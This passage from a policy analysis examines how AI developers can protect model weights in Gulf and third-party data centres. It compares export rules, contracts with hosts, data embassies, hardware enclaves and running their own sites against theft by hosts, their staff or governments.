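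The pages' descriptions of the service don't name the company that operates the GPUs. Microsoft is the most likely candidate, because Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* reports that OpenAI's Emirati customers can store their data in Microsoft's Azure data centres in the UAE. However, that report covers stored conversations, and OpenAI might run its models on another company's machines. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it used its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

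OpenAI lets customers store their data in many more countries than those where it runs its models. The storage locations include India, Japan and Singapore, but storing a conversation in Tokyo doesn't put any weights there.

Other foreign sites are less certain. In 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate projects in Norway and Britain, and xAI announced a data centre in Saudi Arabia with the state-backed company Humain. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with Google and Microsoft about the Abu Dhabi campus. Plans like these change often, and an announcement isn't evidence that model weights are stored at a site.

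### Missiles and drones

On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and another landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). AWS divides its UAE region into three zones so that customers can survive the loss of one, but the attack knocked out two. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscaler, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

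*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. AWS services in the region were still disrupted in September.

In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure (The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

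A drone strike on a data center could make model weights easier to steal. Destroying a server doesn't itself give anyone the weights, and the developer keeps other copies. But after an explosion, firefighters, soldiers and salvage crews need to get in immediately, whether or not anyone has vetted them, and the cameras may have no power. Encrypted disks in the rubble would be safe as long as the key wasn't nearby, but a server still running on backup power would be a much better target for a thief.

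The UAE's response to the attacks creates a harder trade-off between protecting the campus from missiles and securing the weights. According to The Straits Times, officials will probably spread the rest of the campus over several sites, and they are considering underground buildings and air defences. G42 says only that work is progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. Using several sites would prevent a single strike from destroying everything, but it would also mean more buildings to guard, more vetted staff to find, and probably more copies of the weights. Air defences would also bring the host's armed forces, whom the developer can't easily ask to leave, closer to the machines.

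### The American rules

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the first American export controls written for model weights. The "diffusion rule" covered closed models (those whose weights the developer hasn't published) trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It required a licence to send such weights to any country, with easier terms for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies, which did not include the UAE. The rule allowed weights to go abroad under security standards meant to keep adversaries from getting them.

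The rule also limited where American cloud companies could put their chips. A company that wanted general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the allied group. Its data centres had to meet standards that included FedRAMP High. These limits would have kept a country such as the UAE from hosting a large share of an American provider's machines.

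Hardly any of this took effect. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Critics had argued that the rule was too complicated and insulted friendly countries by leaving them off the list. The Abu Dhabi campus was announced the same week.

The Commerce Department promised a replacement but doesn't appear to have issued another general rule for closed weights. The main controls now seem to be the licences that American companies need to send advanced chips to the Gulf, and the agreements that come with them. In November 2025 the department approved the sale to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or the equivalent, subject to security and reporting requirements. The first shipment had arrived by May 2026, according to Khaleej Times'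 *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

Chip licences are a clumsy way to protect model weights. An inspector can count the chips in a building to check that none has gone to China, but the count wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model onto a few disks and carried it out. The licences might include good rules on weights, but the public can't check because the detailed terms aren't published.

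### What Microsoft asked of G42

Microsoft had negotiated private assurances before any of these rules existed. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials worried about G42's links to Chinese companies such as Huawei, so Microsoft and G42 signed what they called an intergovernmental assurance agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments.

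G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, follow rules on who could use the technology, and accept security controls. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that a later phase might involve sending model weights to the UAE, and that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with tightly restricted entry. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, without having to sue a ruling family member's company in an Emirati court.

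The agreement is stronger than a statement of good intentions because a foreign tribunal can order G42 to pay, and G42 has a great deal to lose. But the publicly known terms are mostly about China. They help against a G42 engineer who passes weights to Huawei, but less against the UAE's own security service, because Microsoft would have to detect the secret copying and prove to the arbitrators that the service had done it. Even if Microsoft won, the UAE could pay the penalty and keep the weights.

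### Could a data embassy protect the weights?

Governments have tried a stronger legal arrangement for their own records. Estonia, which worries about Russian cyberattacks and invasion, signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep backup copies of its most important databases in a data centre there, known as a data embassy. The agreement gives the premises protections much like an embassy's. Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission, and Luxembourg's courts can't order a search or seizure.

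Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar commercially. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, describes three kinds of hub. In the first, a foreign government could have a data centre for its own use. In the second, an approved company could run one under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign state. In the third, an ordinary provider could host customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign country. Saudi Arabia doesn't appear to have enacted the draft.

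These arrangements would remove one danger for a developer. A technician at a data embassy could lawfully refuse a secret order from the host government, and the developer's lawyers could cite a treaty. But only states sign treaties, so an American developer would need the US government to negotiate the protection and be willing to enforce it. European sovereignty rules offer no such protection from the host government.

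The law can't do much to protect model weights once the host country decides to break it. In November 1979, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's leaders soon endorsed the seizure, even though Iran had signed a treaty that gave embassies full protection. The International Court of Justice ruled for the United States six months later, but by then the Iranians had the embassy's files. They pieced together shredded documents by hand and published them in dozens of volumes. The ruling couldn't make those documents secret again, and a similar ruling couldn't make stolen weights secret again either.

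Estonia's problem also differs from an AI developer's. Estonia wants at least one copy of its records to survive, and Luxembourg could seriously harm that goal only by destroying or withholding the backup. A developer has plenty of copies and worries that someone else will get one.

The table compares how the main safeguards work against a host government that breaks its promises. The last row assumes the developer keeps the keys in its own country and runs the model in an enclave on chips the host doesn't make.

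| Safeguard | Secret order to local staff | Secret tampering with machines | Open seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on chip licences | Little help, unless an audit finds traces | An inspection might find altered hardware | Washington can stop further chips |
| Contract with the local company | Penalties, if the developer finds out | Same | Penalties, but no way to recover the copy |
| Data embassy | The order is unlawful | The entry is unlawful | The seizure breaks a treaty |
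| Keys at home and an enclave | Mostly effective, since staff can't read the weights | Partly effective; physical attacks remain | The developer can refuse to release keys again, but a running copy is exposed |

The legal safeguards depend on the developer finding out that its weights were taken. A host that openly seized American machines could lose its chips, its investments and perhaps American military protection, so the UAE is very unlikely to do it while the alliance holds. Secretly copying the weights would have almost no consequences for the host unless somebody discovered it. Covert tampering is therefore a greater danger than open seizure, and having the developer's own staff on site is more valuable than a treaty clause.

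### Why go abroad at all?

Electricity is the most practical reason to build abroad. AI developers struggle to get enough of it quickly in the United States, and the UAE is willing to build on a scale that few countries would consider. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, notes that the finished campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

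The Gulf is also a source of capital. In *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, Lee (2026) reports that regional funds are discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, had already invested in OpenAI in 2024. This capital may be hard to replace, but it gives Sheikh Tahnoun influence as an investor as well as a landlord and security official. Refusing a request from him, or even vetting him as RAND advises, might cause a dispute with the government that controls the building.

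The alliance argument for building in the Gulf is that Chinese companies will build there if American companies don't. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026, "We are not hedging." He expects the campus to serve roughly half the world's population. An ambassador will present the deal in the best light, but the UAE does have a good reason to keep its promises, because it would lose a lot if it fell out with Washington. That reason would weaken if China's chips caught up with America's, or if one stolen model became valuable enough to justify the loss.

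A developer can get some of these benefits without sending its best model abroad. It could train its strongest models at home and use the foreign site to serve older ones, so that a theft would do it less harm. The host may not accept that. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. Those agencies could use a model in Texas over an encrypted link, which would be slightly slower but would keep the weights in Texas. If the host insists on having the newest model inside its borders, the developer should ask what the host gains from that.

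The choice of country still affects each of these risks. Norway has independent courts, its data centres have not recently been attacked with missiles, and its security chief does not control the company that owns the data centre. A developer could reasonably accept a Norwegian company's guards and a Norwegian judge's supervision, but in Abu Dhabi insist on using its own staff, holding its own keys and storing only an older model.

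## What does each choice commit a developer to?

A developer that trusts its cloud providers has little to build, but it can't honestly promise to stop thieves who work through those providers. A developer that trusts none of them would have to give up most ordinary cloud regions, at least with today's hardware. It could run its own site instead, but it would usually still need a landlord and a maintenance company.

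A hypothetical developer serves one model from ordinary regions of three clouds. Cloud A bars its staff from customers' memory and rents out enclaves on other companies' chips. Cloud B also bars its staff from customers' memory, but designs its own chips. At Cloud C, engineers can log in to the host machines to fix them. The companies that own A and B also sell AI models. The developer promises to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams and criminal groups "wherever we serve the model".

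### The weakest of three hosts

Suppose a criminal group tries to steal the weights from all three clouds, with a 1 percent chance of success at A, 2 percent at B and 30 percent at C. If the attempts are independent, the group has about a 32 percent chance of getting a copy from at least one of them. Making A perfectly secure would cut that to 31 percent, but raising C to B's standard would cut it to 5 percent.

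These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever one host is much less secure than the others, because they all hold the same weights and a thief needs only one copy. The developer could pay for better protection at Cloud C, serve an older model there, or stop using that cloud. It could also publish a separate promise for each cloud, which would be more honest but wouldn't make the weights safer.

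### Relying on the three companies

If the developer trusts all three providers, it can encrypt the stored weights with each cloud's own key service, limit its employees' access and monitor its accounts. It can also use any region with enough chips and let the clouds run the model inside their own products, as AWS does with Claude on Bedrock.

Its evidence would be the clouds' audit reports and tests of its own accounts and software. Those tests wouldn't show what happens when a technician at Cloud C takes a bribe. If he copied the weights for a criminal group, the developer would have broken its promise without ever having had a defence against him. It should therefore promise less:

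> We protect the weights against corporate espionage teams and criminal groups, but we rely on each company that hosts the weights to stop any theft involving its own systems, employees, contractors or executives.

Few developers would enjoy publishing that sentence, but customers would at least know to ask the cloud providers about the rest.

### Guarding against the clouds' staff

A developer that only partly trusts its providers has to keep readable weights away from everyone at the clouds except senior management. Clouds A and B already do much of this. At Cloud C, the developer would have to negotiate special terms for dedicated machines or withdraw the model. At all three, the developer needs a key service that releases the key only to approved software. Its administrators also shouldn't log in to that service through the cloud's identity system, because of attacks like Storm-0558.

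A review of design documents, like NCC Group's review of Nitro, would be weak evidence that these defences work. A better test would be to plant a dummy weights file at each cloud, give a hired tester a genuine technician's badge and work order, and see whether he can leave with the file. The clouds would have to agree, and very few of their employees could know about the test. If the tester succeeded at any cloud, the developer would know its promise was false.

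The developer would now have to answer for the bribed technician, but not for a theft ordered by Cloud B's executives. The policy should state this without using the word "insider", which Habryka and Karnofsky couldn't agree on:

> We protect the weights against corporate espionage teams, criminal groups, and any employee or contractor of a hosting company who acts without its senior management's approval, but not against theft that the company's senior management approves.

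This costs more than trusting the providers completely, and some repairs would take longer because engineers couldn't inspect a running machine. The developer would also be unable to use any region that couldn't meet its terms.

### Guarding against the clouds themselves

If the developer doesn't trust the providers at all, it needs enclaves on chips the cloud company doesn't make, keys held elsewhere, and software that both sides can check. It can't use Cloud B, because Cloud B's executives control the signing keys for its chips. It can use Cloud C only if Cloud C installs suitable hardware. The developer must also protect every earlier copy of the model, so it can't have trained the model on Cloud B's ordinary machines.

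To test this design, the developer would have to give its testers everything a cloud's management has, including control of the software outside the enclave and time alone with a server. They might well succeed, since researchers have broken protected memory with less than $1,000 of equipment. Without its own guards or better chips, the developer would find it hard to defend this promise for an ordinary region:

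> We protect the weights against corporate espionage teams, criminal groups and every company that hosts the weights, including its executives, employees and contractors, whether they act for themselves or on a government's orders.

The enclaves might slow the model only slightly. Leaving two of the three clouds would harm the developer far more, because it would lose those providers' chips, many of their locations, and customers who buy AI only through their existing cloud provider.

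### Running its own site

The developer could instead leave all three clouds and have its own employees run the servers. It would have to hire guards and night-shift technicians, build its own management network, and replace the hyperscaler's security teams with its own. It could inspect anything without asking permission, but it would need an outside assessor to avoid judging its own security.

It would also need a lot of money and time. In July 2026, Anthropic signed a 20-year lease for a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky. TeraWulf (2026), the landlord, expects about $19 billion in rent, or roughly $950 million a year, and plans to open the first part in the second half of 2027. The chips add much more to the cost. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of an 824-megawatt site in Texas at $31.2 billion.

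A few American sites also couldn't serve customers who need their data processed in Germany or Japan. The developer might accept all this in exchange for a stronger promise:

> Only our own employees may handle machines that hold readable weights. We protect the weights against corporate espionage teams, criminal groups, any one of those employees acting alone, and everyone at the companies that own, build, guard or maintain the site.

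The table shows which thefts would break each of the four promises. On the developer's own site, "host" means the landlord and its contractors.

| Theft | Trusted provider | Partly trusted provider | Untrusted provider | Own site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a login stolen from the developer's administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals bribe the host's technician | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
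| The host's technician steals the weights for himself | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The host's executives order a copy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The host's executives obey a secret government order | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Does the landlord take the provider's place?

AI developers have moved towards dedicated sites since 2025, mostly to get more computing power. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in data centres with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) calls it the first major build-out that Anthropic took on directly instead of through a cloud partner. In its announcement, Anthropic emphasises efficiency and doesn't mention weight security or say who will operate the sites.

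By June 2026, Anthropic was planning to lease and operate data centres itself and had preliminary agreements for more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. But other companies still do important work at its sites. TeraWulf tells investors it wants to keep "operational control" of its campuses. According to ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic*, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining handle the data centre infrastructure for the Google-designed chips that Anthropic is buying, while Fluidstack sets up and maintains the equipment.

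In August, Anthropic, Macquarie (an asset manager) and GIC (which manages Singapore's foreign reserves) announced a company called Theseus Infrastructure. Macquarie (2026) says Theseus will "develop, operate and lease" sites for Anthropic. "Operate" could mean running the power and cooling or maintaining the servers. Replacing a faulty chip requires entering the server room, while repairing a cooling plant may not.

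A landlord therefore takes on only part of the cloud provider's role. It doesn't run the hypervisor, control plane or key service, so its executives can't copy the weights without sending someone to the machines. But it still controls the building, and the maintenance company has much the same access to the hardware as a cloud technician. Landlords may also have less experience of keeping out spies. TeraWulf, for example, was a leading bitcoin miner before it moved into AI, according to *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026).

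The building's owner can also change during the lease. When TeraWulf announced Anthropic's lease, it also announced that it was selling its majority share in a Texas site to a group led by Fluidstack. A developer that vets its landlord only once could have a different one for most of a 20-year lease, so it should negotiate a say in any sale.

OpenAI's Stargate project had seven American locations by April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. At the flagship site in Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so the site is dedicated to OpenAI but still has a cloud company in it. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists four other companies as partners or developers there. OpenAI seems to have more control elsewhere, since in November it made promises to local communities about "the campuses we own and operate", according to Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data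 centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*.

Sometimes a developer relies on a chain of hosts. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* describes a Texas site where Anthropic would rent computing from Lambda, Hut 8 would develop the campus, and Nvidia would reportedly hold the lease. Nvidia also supplies the chips and has invested in Lambda. An enclave on Nvidia's chips would protect the weights less well from the host's management if Nvidia also leased the building.

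These sites strengthen a promise about every host only if the developer removes its weights from less secure hosts. Anthropic is adding sites while keeping its existing cloud providers. It has committed more than $100 billion to AWS over ten years, according to *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026).

### Hosts that are investors and competitors

Google hosts Claude, sells the competing Gemini models and has invested in Anthropic. It also supports Anthropic's landlords financially, and agreed to guarantee TeraWulf's debt for the Kentucky site. In an earlier deal, it backed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations and received warrants for about 14 percent of TeraWulf, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*. A guarantee doesn't give Google access to the server room, but if a landlord defaulted, Google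 might have a say in who ran the building next. Anthropic's lease should therefore limit what a guarantor can do.

Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which trains the rival Grok models. Heffernan reports in *SpaceX* that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. SpaceX could gain more from Claude's weights than a bitcoin miner could, but stealing them would risk $15 billion a year in rent.

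Microsoft has a similar mix of incentives with OpenAI. Its deals with OpenAI brought in about $10 billion in one quarter, nearly 11 percent of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). It also kept its 27 percent stake when the companies revised their agreement in April 2026, as The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports. Both give Microsoft good reason not to betray OpenAI. But *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes Microsoft as now free to compete directly with OpenAI. OpenAI would also struggle to leave Azure if it suspected Microsoft, since it agreed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

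Microsoft may not need to steal OpenAI's weights, because it may already have rights to them. Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were due to end by 2030 at the latest. Microsoft (2025) said this category excluded model weights and the code for running models, and that it kept its rights to both. The current agreement gives it a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032", according to Microsoft (2026). That summary doesn't mention weights, but the licence probably still covers those of released models. It is less clear whether the licence covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the 2025 agreement counted as research.

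If a contract entitles a host to a readable copy, the developer can't treat that host as untrusted. Using an enclave to hide the weights from the host would be pointless, because the host already has them. If the host uses its copy within the licence, that isn't theft, so it wouldn't break a developer's promise to stop corporate spies. But a criminal group could steal the host's copy, however well the developer protected its own. A developer that licenses its weights should therefore count every company with a copy as a host, even if it never serves the model to the developer's customers.
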